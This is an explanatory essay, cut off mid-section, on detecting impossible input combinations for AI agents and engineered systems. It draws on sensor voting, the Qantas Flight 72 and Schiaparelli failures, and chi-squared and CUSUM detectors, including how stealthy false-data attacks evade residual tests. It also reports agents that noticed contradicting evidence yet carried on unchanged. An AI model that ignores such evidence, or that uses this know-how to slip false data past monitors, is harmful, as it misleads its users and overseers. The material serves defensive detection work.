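# Impossible combinations of inputs as alarms for AI agents

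## What an impossible combination of inputs shows

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool may be a web search, a database, a program or an interface to a sensor, and a tool return is the output it gives the agent. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools by what they can do to the world. Lookup tools read information, verify tools check something without changing it, and commit tools make changes, such as sending an email, deleting a file or moving money. A monitor is a separate program or model that checks the inputs or steps while the agent runs and can raise an alarm.

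Some of an agent's inputs will be wrong. A few of those look wrong on sight, and others look fine until someone sets two of them side by side. In one of the test tasks that Liu and colleagues built, the agent has to match peaks in a user's heart rate with a location log and a symptom log. Two entries in the location log put the user at places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. Neither place is strange, and neither is either time. Together they imply a speed of

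7 km ÷ (10/60) h = 42 km/h,

which top sprinters touch for a second or two and nobody on foot holds for ten minutes.

Inputs like these form an implausible combination, meaning that each is acceptable alone but they could not, or almost never would, occur together. A plausibility check tests whether inputs could all be true together, given physics, logic or known limits. A failed check establishes less than one might think, which limits what an agent can reasonably do in response.

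### Out of range, impossible, contradictory or merely rare

It is easy to lump four different things together as "bad input".

An agent can catch a single out-of-range value by comparing one number with one limit. *When Tools Fail*, a benchmark of corrupted tool returns, includes examples such as a count of minus five items. An instruction can also contain an out-of-range value. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, includes a request to set an air conditioner to 160°F.

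In a physically impossible combination, each value is within its limits, and the conflict shows only when the values are checked against a fact about the world. The location log is one example. Another request from *Just Do It!?*, for a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago", is a second. Searching for a video is reasonable, and a date 46 years back is valid, but YouTube has existed only since 2005.

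A logical contradiction is a set of statements that cannot all be true, or of instructions that cannot all be carried out. Recognizing one requires no facts about the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of a request for a nonstop flight with at least one stop. Tool returns can also contradict themselves. The recipes for corruption in *When Tools Fail* (2026) include a total of 10 beside a list of two items, and an average price of 100 computed from two prices of 50. No additional fact could make that average correct, in the way that a car could explain the location log.

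Some events are merely rare. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020), a survey of methods for finding odd points in a series of measurements, gives two examples. One is a temperature of 35°C in Germany, which is normal in summer but anomalous in winter, and the other is a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week. Statisticians call the withdrawals a collective anomaly, which *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) describes as an abnormal pattern of points that often look normal individually. The withdrawals only partly resemble the location log. They depart from the customer's habits but break no law of nature, and every record of them may be accurate.

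Rare inputs can be hard to tell from impossible ones. *When Tools Fail* lists a temperature of −50°C in a city among its violations of "physics/common sense", but Yakutsk, in Siberia, has winter days that cold. Scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) inspect every profile from its ocean floats after the automatic checks, because telling bad data from unexpected but real phenomena takes considerable expertise.

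### The assumption inside the check

The log implies a speed of 42 km/h, which is far too fast for walking but ordinary for a drive across town. *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue* (2024), which models where a lost hiker may have got to, uses an average walking speed of 3.87 km/h over rough ground. At that pace a person covers about 650 metres in ten minutes, roughly an eleventh of the distance the log implies.

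Liu and colleagues describe the jump as "physically implausible for a pedestrian". This check uses the two pairs of coordinates, the two timestamps and an assumption that the user was walking. The coordinates and timestamps don't show how the user travelled, so the assumption may be the false input. If the user took a taxi, both entries are accurate, and an agent that rejected them as corrupt would discard good data.

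A location log tracks a device, so using it to place a person also assumes that the person was carrying the device. In *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), a simulated city in which language models work on invented crimes, a man reports that his partner left home and never arrived. The man's phone stays at home throughout, while the car registered to him moves through the city. An investigator who assumes the man was with his phone will conclude that someone else was driving. That may be true, but the man may also have driven the car himself and left his phone at home.

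Speed checks at sea have the same weakness. The marine_qc software for checking marine observations includes a speed limit meant for drifting buoys. Its documentation warns that such a simple check easily gives wrong results for ships, which pause and cross their own paths, and that position errors cause false fails, particularly in fast currents. Someone then has to reinstate the good observations that failed the check.

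### What follows from a conflict

Written out in full, the case against the location log rests on five statements:

1. The first entry gives the right place.
2. The second entry gives the right place.
3. Both timestamps are right.
4. The device was with its owner.
5. The owner was on foot.

Nobody covers 7 km on foot in ten minutes, so these inputs cannot all be true. In general, if A, B and C cannot all be true, at least one of them is false, because not-(A and B and C) is equivalent to not-A or not-B or not-C. This rule does not identify which one is false, and more than one may be.

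Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made this point about experiments early in the twentieth century. Physicists always derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with everything they assume about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction proves that there is an error somewhere, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and gave up the belief that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they tried the same approach and postulated a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. This time the error was in Newton's mechanics, and nobody could explain Mercury's orbit until Einstein did.

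*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) turned the logic into a procedure for machines. Given a description of a system and an observation of it, a conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working normally. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make the description and the observation consistent again, with no component that could be left out. Every diagnosis must therefore contain at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. It receives 1, 0 and 1, and both of its output digits are wrong. There are three possible diagnoses. One particular gate may have failed, which would make both outputs wrong, or either of two pairs of gates may have failed together. This observation isn't enough to tell which is right, so Reiter proposes taking more measurements.

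In the location log, the five statements form a single conflict set, so there are five diagnoses with one member each, and the conflict gives no reason to prefer any of them. A second conflict can rule some of them out. artint.info's *Proving by Contradiction*, a page from an AI textbook, has an electrical example in which one component appears in two conflicts and so could explain both by itself. Suppose a third log entry, two minutes after the second, puts the device back where it started. The return trip would require a speed of 210 km/h, which rules out a drive across town as well. Only two of the five single errors could then explain both conflicts, a wrong second position or wrong timestamps, though a pair of simultaneous errors remains possible.

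When inputs contradict each other, a program that must decide which one is wrong without further evidence will decide arbitrarily. Argo floats drift through the oceans and record temperature and salinity at successive depths, and the pressure readings in a profile should run steadily in one direction. *Implementation of Argo Real Time Quality Controls by Coriolis* (Rannou, Cabanes and colleagues, 2017) works through a profile that begins 0, 1, 2, 1, 2. A test that starts from the shallow end passes the first reading of 1 and flags the second. The same test started from the deep end flags the first and passes the second, so the result depends on where the programmer chose to start.

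Inputs can also agree and all be wrong. Two entries 400 metres apart would pass the walking check even if the user had spent the day in another country. According to INCOIS, the Indian National Centre for Ocean Information Services, if someone supplies the wrong figures for converting a float sensor's raw counts into physical values, every reading comes out wrong, and the profile can still pass all the automatic tests. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent inputs wrong in the same way.

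*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where both limits appear. An agent's log has a valid cryptographic signature and records three external emails with attachments. Nothing in the log alone looks wrong, but the mail gateway recorded four such emails. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper's verdict on the fourth email is "undecidable", which seems right, and it specifies what the operator would have to record to settle the question next time.

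A conflict between inputs also doesn't show why an input is false. The cause can be a fault. In 2016, the Mars lander Schiaparelli's computer calculated an altitude below ground while the lander was still in the air. The cause can also be deception. In a *Kierston & KierstonBench* scenario, a caller reports an armed man forcing his way into a house, but location records show that the caller's phone is nowhere near the house and that no other phone is approaching it. Or the input may be part of a test, since researchers such as Liu and colleagues alter a record on purpose to see what an agent does.

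### From expectation to action

A system goes through five steps to get from an impossible input to a sensible response, and it can fail at any of them. For the location log, the steps are as follows.

1. Expectation: something has to fix what the inputs should look like. A walker at 3.87 km/h covers about 0.65 km in ten minutes.
2. Discrepancy: the log shows 7 km, which is 6.35 km too many. Where the expectation comes from a model of the system, engineers call the difference between measurement and prediction a residual.
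3. Threshold: this is the size of discrepancy above which the system raises an alarm. Set it too low and there will be false alarms, with nothing wrong; set it too high and there will be misses, silence when something is.
4. Fault isolation: someone or something has to work out which of the conflicting inputs is the wrong one.
5. Fallback action: this is whatever the system does once the alarm is up.

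The right threshold depends on the instrument. *Scalable Mining of Daily Behavioral Patterns in Context Sensing Life-Log Data* (2014) notes that phones mostly record their location from cell towers, and allows for an accuracy of only 800 to 1,000 metres. If each of two positions can be off by a kilometre, the distance between them can be off by two. The 7 km in the log is well beyond that error. Two entries 2 km apart would also imply a speed that no walker reaches (12 km/h), but the phone might not have moved at all, so a check that ignored the error could raise a false alarm.

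A system often cannot fully isolate the faulty input, and its fallback has to allow for that. When an Argo reading jumps because a digit has rolled over, like a car's odometer passing 99,999, the data centre cannot be sure in real time which side of the jump is wrong. Rannou and colleagues report that it flags the jumped values as bad and gives the rest of the profile a milder warning flag. Under a manual from the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC, 2017), when a station's position fails a speed test, the operator gets a chart of the platform's track and decides from that. An agent with the location log could ask the user how they travelled, or report the heart-rate peaks and leave the places out. A clarifying question or an explicit refusal counts as abstention if it replaces the requested action. Asking is probably the least committal action here, meaning the available action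 that does least harm and keeps most options open, whichever input proves wrong.

Control engineers have long used separate words for noticing an anomaly and acting on it. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines monitoring as recording information and indicating anomalies, and supervision as monitoring that also takes appropriate action. The distinction is useful for language-model agents because they can notice evidence of an error without acting on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 of them, or 72%, something contradicting the agent's mistaken belief or action had turned up before the failure showed. In 41 of those runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged, and in only 7 did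 agents act on it. Because the study looked at failures, these figures don't measure how often agents catch such conflicts in time. Across the whole sample, some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or a retry, but none fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the agent's next action but not the belief behind it, so the same loop came back in a different form.

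## Limits, cross-checks and voting among sensors

Engineers automated plausibility checks long before language-model agents existed. The simplest checks compare a reading with a fixed limit, with the same sensor's previous reading, or with a reading from another sensor. Automatic weather stations, which run unattended, need all three. Zahumenský (2004) proposed numerical values for these checks to an expert team of the World Meteorological Organization in *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*.

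### Limits on a single sensor

A range limit rejects any value outside a fixed interval. Zahumenský suggests −80°C to +60°C for air temperature, 0 to 100% for relative humidity and 0 to 75 metres per second for wind speed. Limits this wide suit a station almost anywhere on Earth and should rarely cause a false alarm, but they miss many errors, such as a broken thermometer that shows 30°C in Oslo in January. Tighter limits have to vary with the place and the season, and Zahumenský leaves those mostly to the national data centre.

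A limit on the rate of change catches some of the errors that a range limit misses. If a station samples the temperature every ten seconds, a sample more than 2°C away from the one before it is suspect, and the program leaves it out of that minute's average. The program still compares the next sample with the suspect one. If the readings are 20, 35, 20 and 20°C, the program drops the 35 and the good 20 after it, which is a small loss, and accepts the last 20.

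Given 20, 35, 35, 35, the same program drops only the first 35. The second passes because it matches the one before, so a sensor that jumps to a wrong value and stays there is back in the average ten seconds later. Zahumenský has another test for the one-minute averages, with a limit of 3°C, but it also compares each value only with the one before. A program could instead compare every sample with the last accepted one, but then a real jump would lock the sensor out, because every later reading would be too far from the old value. Neither rule is safe in every case, so the designer has to decide when to readmit a sensor that has failed a check.

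A stuck sensor passes both kinds of limit, since its value is reasonable and never jumps. Requiring a minimum amount of change can catch it. Zahumenský treats an air temperature as suspect if it has varied by less than 0.1°C over an hour. Oceanographers use similar tests. In its manual for dissolved oxygen, QARTOD, a US programme for checking ocean data in real time, requires a range test and strongly recommends tests for spikes, rate of change and flat lines. *Quality Control*, from the Ocean Observatories Initiative, describes automated tests, with range tests in the first phase of the work and flat-line tests in the second.

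Flat-line tests don't help where the correct reading is nearly constant. Rate gyros, which measure how fast a vehicle is turning, normally read close to zero on a spacecraft in orbit. NASA engineers working on the Space Shuttle found that a gyro stuck at zero was impossible to detect under these conditions, even with four units to compare. The hidden failure could also later lead the system to isolate a gyro that was working.

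### Two readings that should agree

Some cross-checks compare different quantities. The dew point, the temperature at which air becomes saturated with moisture, cannot be higher than the air temperature, and a gust cannot be slower than the average wind. Zahumenský's list also includes rain from a cloudless sky, and sunshine with no solar radiation. In these two cases the program marks both values as suspect, because the pair does not show which instrument is wrong. Zahumenský limits these tests to periods of ten minutes or less, presumably because a shower can pass and the sky can clear within an hour, so both records could be accurate.

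The proposal gives each kind of failure its own label. A value out of range is "erroneous", one that jumps or sticks is "doubtful", and two values that cannot both be right are "inconsistent". The station should also transmit which check failed, because a user of the data can do more with "inconsistent with the cloud reading" than with a general warning.

The other kind of cross-check uses two sensors that measure the same thing. Take readings of 2.1 and 50.6 degrees for an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. The 48.5-degree difference is enough to detect a fault, but it would be the same whichever sensor had failed, so the pair alone can't isolate the faulty one. Identifying 50.6 as the bad reading also requires the knowledge that airliners don't cruise at such an angle.

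A system doesn't need to determine which of two conflicting readings is wrong if it can do without both. Each flight-control computer on the Airbus A330 has two channels that do the same calculation separately. If their results differ by too much for too long, the computer stops performing the affected function and another computer takes over. Boeing's redesigned control function for the 737 MAX likewise stops acting when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. This approach requires a spare system or a crew that can do the job instead.

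### Two out of three

With a third sensor, a system can often isolate the fault as well. Suppose the three readings are 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees. The mean is

(2.1 + 2.3 + 50.6) ÷ 3 = 18.3 degrees,

which is close to none of them. The median, the middle value when they are put in order, is 2.3. If the faulty sensor had shown 500 degrees, the mean would have risen to 168 and the median would still be 2.3. One bad sensor can pull a mean as far as it likes, but it can't push the median of three beyond the two good readings.

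The median supplies a usable value. A program can also compare the readings in pairs to decide which sensor to stop trusting. Here the differences are 0.2, 48.3 and 48.5 degrees, so with a threshold of 2 degrees, for example, the first two sensors agree and the third conflicts with both. In Reiter's terms, there are two conflict sets, and only the third sensor appears in both. Either the third sensor is wrong, or the first two are both wrong by nearly the same amount. A program that uses two-out-of-three voting discards the second diagnosis as too unlikely.

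The threshold must be set carefully, because healthy sensors never agree exactly. On the Shuttle, an input could sometimes be within normal variation and still be too far off for the system to operate. NASA's engineers then had to tighten the tolerance, which risked more false alarms. Statistical tests on residuals can set the threshold more systematically.

The benefit of voting is easy to calculate if the sensors fail independently. Let each one be right with probability p. The vote succeeds if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). Together that makes

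R = p²(3 − 2p).

For p = 0.99, R is 0.9997. A single sensor would be wrong once in 100 readings, and the vote about three times in 10,000. (If p is below one half, voting makes matters worse.)

### When sensors fail together

The formula's result depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a single cause makes two of the three sensors wrong in the same way, the vote fails about 13 times in 10,000. Ten of those failures come from the common cause, and better sensors would reduce only the other three.

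A single cause can disable several sensors at once, as ice did in the crash of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, in 2008. According to BEA, the French air-accident investigation bureau, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight. Flight Safety Foundation reports that workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without shielding the sensors properly, and that water got into at least two of the three and froze during the flight. The crew did not know about the blockage and lost control during low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude. All seven people on board died. Two sensors that freeze at similar angles give similar readings, so a simple vote would reject a third sensor that still worked.

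Sensors can also share an error because of where they sit. The A330 and the related A340 have one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can both be off by a similar amount. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes this happening on an A340 test flight in December 1991. The two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the software rejected the left-hand one, which was correct.

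Voting among copies of a program does not catch a wrong input that they all receive. The Saturn V rocket's computer used majority voting among three identical copies of each logic module, which protected against a broken circuit, but NASA notes that every copy received the same inputs. Similarly, an agent that confirms a figure with three web searches would have only one observation if the three pages it found were copied from one press release.

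### Qantas Flight 72

After the 1991 test flight, Airbus redesigned the way its flight-control computers handled the angle of attack. The new software removed the problem with the right-hand sensors and introduced another, which stayed hidden for sixteen years. The ATSB set out the rules, which in simplified form were these:

1. The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side of the aircraft, with a limit on how fast that value could change.
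2. Every 40 milliseconds they compared all three sensors with the median. If one was too far from it for more than a second, they rejected that sensor's air-data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 was too far from the median, they also stopped using current readings and held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2, without a fresh comparison with the median and without the limit on its rate of change.

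The fourth rule required a new reading before another hold could begin, because Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely fly on a stored value during rapid manoeuvres. The rules handled a single short spike, because it was over by the end of the hold, and a lasting error, because the second rule removed the unit after one second. They failed if a first spike lasted less than a second and another was present when the hold ended.

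On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send brief wrong values. These units supply the aircraft's computers with speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. The faulty unit probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. It marked most of its wrong air data as valid. In the first recorded spike, the angle of attack reading went from 2.1 degrees to 50.6 and back in three successive one-second samples, and the software filtered it out.

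Just under two minutes later, two spikes arrived with the critical spacing. Airbus's simulations reproduced what happened next. The first spike started a hold at 2.3 degrees. At the end of the hold sensor 1 was showing 50.6 again, and the computers took the average:

(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 = 26.45 degrees.

A real angle of 26 degrees, the ATSB's rounded figure, would mean that the aircraft was about to stall, and two automatic protections responded by moving the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold. Then the limit on rate of change, which normally kept spikes out, slowed the return to the correct value. The protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

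The aircraft dropped 690 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The ATSB found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, including nine crew members. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

The redundant computers were little help. During the first pitch-down, the two channels of the computer in charge disagreed only because they had sampled the spike at slightly different moments. The disagreement disqualified that computer, and control passed to others that ran the same software on the same data, one of which commanded the second pitch-down.

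A range limit on each input might have done better. The software applied its limit, −10 to +30 degrees, to the value used for control, after averaging had already reduced 50.6 degrees to 26. If the result had been above 30, the computers would have switched off one of the two protections, leaving about 6 degrees of elevator movement instead of 10. The ATSB lists range checks on the separate inputs among the features that, in hindsight, would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect. It also lists a comparison of the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. An aircraft in steady level flight with its nose slightly raised cannot have an angle of attack of 50 degrees.

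Nobody found the gap because Airbus had considered single spikes and steadily drifting readings but not repeated spikes, which neither it nor the unit's manufacturer had seen a unit produce. Airbus had concluded that the design could withstand any failure of one unit. The ATSB judged that the designers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the software, especially at the transitions between modes.

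A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the flaw caused a pitch-down. That rate, about 3.6 per 100 million flight hours, was within the certification guidance for an event of this severity. It is weaker evidence of how well the check handled a spiking unit, because such units were extremely rare. The ATSB knows of three cases, including this one. In 2006 the same unit on the same aircraft produced false stall warnings for half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path. In December 2008 the crew of another A330 promptly followed a new procedure and cut off the unit's air data. The software therefore had to handle prolonged spikes on two known flights, and it pitched the aircraft down on one of them.

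Airbus then rewrote the software again. The new version still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second hold and has additional checks that the three sensors agree. If a sensor swings repeatedly, the software also rejects that unit for the rest of the flight. Under the old rules, a unit could fail the comparison any number of times and come back, as long as each failure was short. The flight recorder, which sampled the angle only once a second, captured 42 spikes from a unit that the computers never rejected.

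### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to practise a landing, but it crashed. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the inquiry into the cause. One sensor measured the lander's rotation and acceleration, and a radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis. To turn that distance into an altitude, the software needed the lander's tilt, which it calculated by adding up the measured rotation over time. An error in the measured rotation would therefore stay in the calculated tilt.

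The Schiaparelli lander's parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km, and the lander swung beneath it faster than the rotation sensor could measure. The sensor saturated, or reached its maximum reading, and raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate, but it was swinging back and forth. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) puts the flag's duration at about one second, and by the end the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees. The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. By simple proportion, that would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

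The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally, tilted by less than 3 degrees. The software had it almost upside down. The altitude is the radar distance multiplied by the cosine of the tilt, and the cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative. Take a radar distance of 3.7 km as an illustration:

3.7 km × cos 165° = 3.7 km × (−0.966) = −3.6 km.

With the correct tilt, the same distance would have given an altitude of about 3.7 km. The radar was working properly throughout.

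The software compared changes in velocity and altitude measured by the radar with those from the rotation and acceleration sensor. After this check had failed for more than five seconds, the software began using the radar data anyway, as designed, because landing was impossible without the radar. The designers had considered only a faulty radar as an explanation for a failed check, so the software never tested whether the attitude estimate was wrong.

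From there, the lander carried out its programmed steps correctly with a false altitude. An altitude below the limit for releasing the parachute triggered the release. Two seconds later the braking thrusters started. The rule for stopping them used the lander's energy, the sum of a part that depends on height and a part that depends on speed. With the illustrative altitude of −3.6 km, Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s² and a speed of, say, 100 m/s, the energy per kilogram would be

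3.7 × (−3,600) + 100² ÷ 2 ≈ −8,300 joules.

That is far below zero, so the condition for stopping the thrusters was met at once, and they cut out after three seconds, the shortest time the software allowed. They should have fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander switched on its ground systems as if it had already landed, fell freely from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h.

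The lander's own radar contradicted the attitude estimate. It was receiving echoes from the ground, which it could not have done if the lander had been nearly upside down. The inquiry's recommended checks include a simple range limit that rejects negative altitudes, and another check that would have caught the altitude changing from 3.7 km to a negative number within a second.

### Accepting bad data again and answering an alarm wrongly

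Both systems detected a discrepancy, but each was designed to use the suspect data once a timer ran out. The designers included the timers because neither vehicle could go on indefinitely without the measurement. But the two checks failed at different points.

On Flight 72, the first spike triggered the check, and the response was sound for 1.2 seconds. The software then started using the sensor again because the time was up, without testing whether it had recovered. Two sensors were still showing normal angles, so another comparison with the median at that moment would have exposed the second spike. Schiaparelli's check was still failing when the software overrode it, so testing again would have produced the same alarm. The lander lacked fault isolation. Its software was right to use the radar, which was accurate, but combined the radar data with the one input that was wrong.

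The remedies therefore differ. Airbus could fix its software by changing the conditions under which it starts using a sensor again. On Schiaparelli, an extra altitude check would only have raised another alarm, because the lander had no plan for descending with a bad attitude estimate. Tolker-Nielsen suggests that it could have recalculated its tilt from the radar and perhaps still have landed. The inquiry accordingly recommended back-up landing modes as well as better checks.

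## Testing readings against a model of the system

Limits and voting require little knowledge of the system behind the sensors. An engineer who can describe how the system behaves can also calculate the expected next reading from earlier readings and the commands sent to the machinery, then test the difference between the actual and expected readings. This allows one check to combine very different inputs. For example, a pump setting can't be compared directly with a water level, but it determines how fast the level should rise.

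### Predicting the next reading

Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a pump that fills an upper tank, which drains into a lower one. The outflow from the upper tank depends on the square root of its level. With their coefficients and, for illustration, steps of one second, the model of the upper tank is

next level = level + 1.75 × pump setting − 0.1544 × √level.

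Suppose the level is 0.90, on a scale where it must stay below 1, and the pump setting is 0.08. The model predicts

0.90 + 0.140 − 0.146 = 0.894.

If the sensor then shows 0.94, the residual is 0.94 − 0.894 = 0.046. That level is within range, and a rise of 0.04 would be normal with the pump at 0.106. The reading is implausible only in combination with a pump setting of 0.08. Errors like this matter because the controller acts on the readings. In one of the simulations, false readings from the upper tank made both tanks overflow.

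No model is exact, so a program that only predicted would gradually lose touch with the real system. Engineers often use a Kalman filter, which repeats three steps:

1. Predict the next readings from the current estimate of the system's state and the latest commands.
2. Subtract the prediction from the measurement. In symbols, r = y − Cx̂, where y holds the actual readings, x̂ is the estimated state and the matrix C translates a state into readings.
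3. Move the estimate part of the way towards the measurement, further if the sensors are accurate and the model is rough.

The third step also shifts the estimate towards a wrong reading, so a lasting error can partly disappear from later residuals.

### One score for several residuals

Whether 0.046 is a large residual depends on how much the residuals scatter when nothing is wrong. With one sensor, a program can divide the residual by its standard deviation. With several, it also has to allow for residuals that normally rise and fall together. The covariance matrix Σ holds both kinds of information, and the chi-squared statistic combines it with the residuals in a single score:

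z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

For one sensor this is just r²/σ², the square of the number of standard deviations. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how the threshold follows from the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. If the noise is Gaussian, z has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. For two sensors, the probability that a healthy system scores above t is e^(−t/2). Setting this to 1% gives

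t = −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21.

At one reading a second, a 1% false alarm rate means 864 false alarms a day. An operator who wanted only one a day would have to raise the threshold to about 22.7. The calculation uses no information about the faults themselves, so it gives the false alarm rate but not how often the test will miss a fault.

The matrix Σ is what makes this a test of combinations. Take two residuals, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.95 between them. The score works out as

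z = (r₁² − 2 × 0.95 × r₁r₂ + r₂²) ÷ (1 − 0.95²).

The pair (1.5, 1.5) scores (4.5 − 4.275) ÷ 0.0975 = 2.3, well below the threshold of 9.21. The pair (1.5, −1.5) scores (4.5 + 4.275) ÷ 0.0975 = 90, far above it. A residual of 1.5 standard deviations is not unusual by itself, since a healthy sensor produces one at least that large about 13% of the time. A test that left out the correlation would give both pairs a score of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 and pass them.

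The second pair scores so high because its two residuals differ by much more than usual. With a correlation of 0.95, the difference between the residuals has a variance of only 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32. The second pair differs by 3, about 9.5 standard deviations, and 9.5 squared is about 90.

As with the location log, the score doesn't identify which input is false. The false input may be an assumption, in this case the model's figure of 0.95, which would be wrong if whatever used to move the two readings together no longer does.

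### Small errors that persist

A one-step test judges each set of readings alone, so an error can stay just below its threshold forever. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + r(k) − d).

Here r(k) is the size of the residual at step k, and d is an allowance for ordinary noise. The sum starts at zero, can't go below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. In the table, residuals are in standard deviations, d is 1, and the threshold for the sum is 4. The one-step test has a limit of 2.58, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% for one sensor. The readings are biased from step 4 onward.

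| Step | Size of residual | Residual minus d | Sum after the step | One-step test | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | silent | silent |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | silent | silent |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | silent | silent |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | silent | silent |
| 7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | silent | silent |
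| 8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | silent | alarm |

The allowance d has to be larger than the average size of a healthy residual, which for Gaussian noise is about 0.8 standard deviations. With a smaller d, the sum would climb even in a healthy system and eventually reach any threshold. With a much larger d, the sum would keep falling back to zero during a real fault. Murguia and Ruths feed the chi-squared score into the sum instead of the size of the residual, and prove that the sum stays bounded in a healthy system if d is greater than the number of sensors.

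No simple formula gives the threshold for the sum. Chamanbaz and colleagues note that engineers usually find it by running many simulations, while Murguia and Ruths approximate the sum by a chain of discrete states and calculate the false-alarm rate from that. (Researchers have since applied the same sum to language-model agents.)

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) examines a compromise between the one-step test and the cumulative sum: adding up the chi-squared scores of only the last few steps. For two sensors and a window of ten steps, the 1% threshold is 37.6, so a lasting error can score an average of about 3.8 per step without raising an alarm. The limit is 9.21 under the one-step test and little more than 2 under a tightly set cumulative sum. The window is easier to tune than the cumulative sum because its threshold comes straight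 from the chi-squared distribution.

### Residuals that aren't random enough

Residuals from a healthy system should look like noise, so a pattern in them is suspicious even if each residual is small. Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, count how often the chi-squared score falls above or below a reference point such as its median, which is 1.39 for two sensors. Ten scores between 3 and 4 would all fall far below the threshold of 9.21, but a healthy system would produce ten scores in a row above the median only once in 1,024 tries.

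Bonczek and Bezzo's detector adds one for every score above the reference and subtracts one for every score below it, and a second counter tracks runs in the other direction. Noise in a healthy system will also push a counter to its limit now and then, so the detector compares how often this happens with the expected rate. They combine it with a cumulative sum because the signs don't show how large an error is. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2021) also tests the changes from each score to the next, which can be the wrong size or switch between rises and falls at the wrong rate. Bonczek and Bezzo tried both methods only on a simulated ground vehicle.

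Residuals can also be too small. The usual chi-squared test treats a score near zero as excellent agreement, but real meters are noisy, and their readings never fit the model that closely for long. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studied false power-grid readings generated by neural networks trained on past records. A network trained to minimize squared error learns the average reading for each situation, which contains little random noise, so the false readings fitted the grid model better than true ones would have.

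The remedy is to raise an alarm when the score is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. On two simulated grids, this two-sided test detected up to 99% of the false readings, while the usual test, with a similar false-alarm rate, caught at most 5%. Like the flat-line test for weather stations, the two-sided test checks for missing noise, but in the residuals rather than in the readings. A forger who knew about the test might be able to add the noise back, but the experiments did not include this case.

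### Errors that fit the model

Some errors do not change the residuals. Suppose pipes A and B join to form pipe C, and each has a flow meter. The meters correctly show 10, 20 and 30 litres per second. There are three readings but only two unknowns, the flows in A and B, so one reading is redundant.

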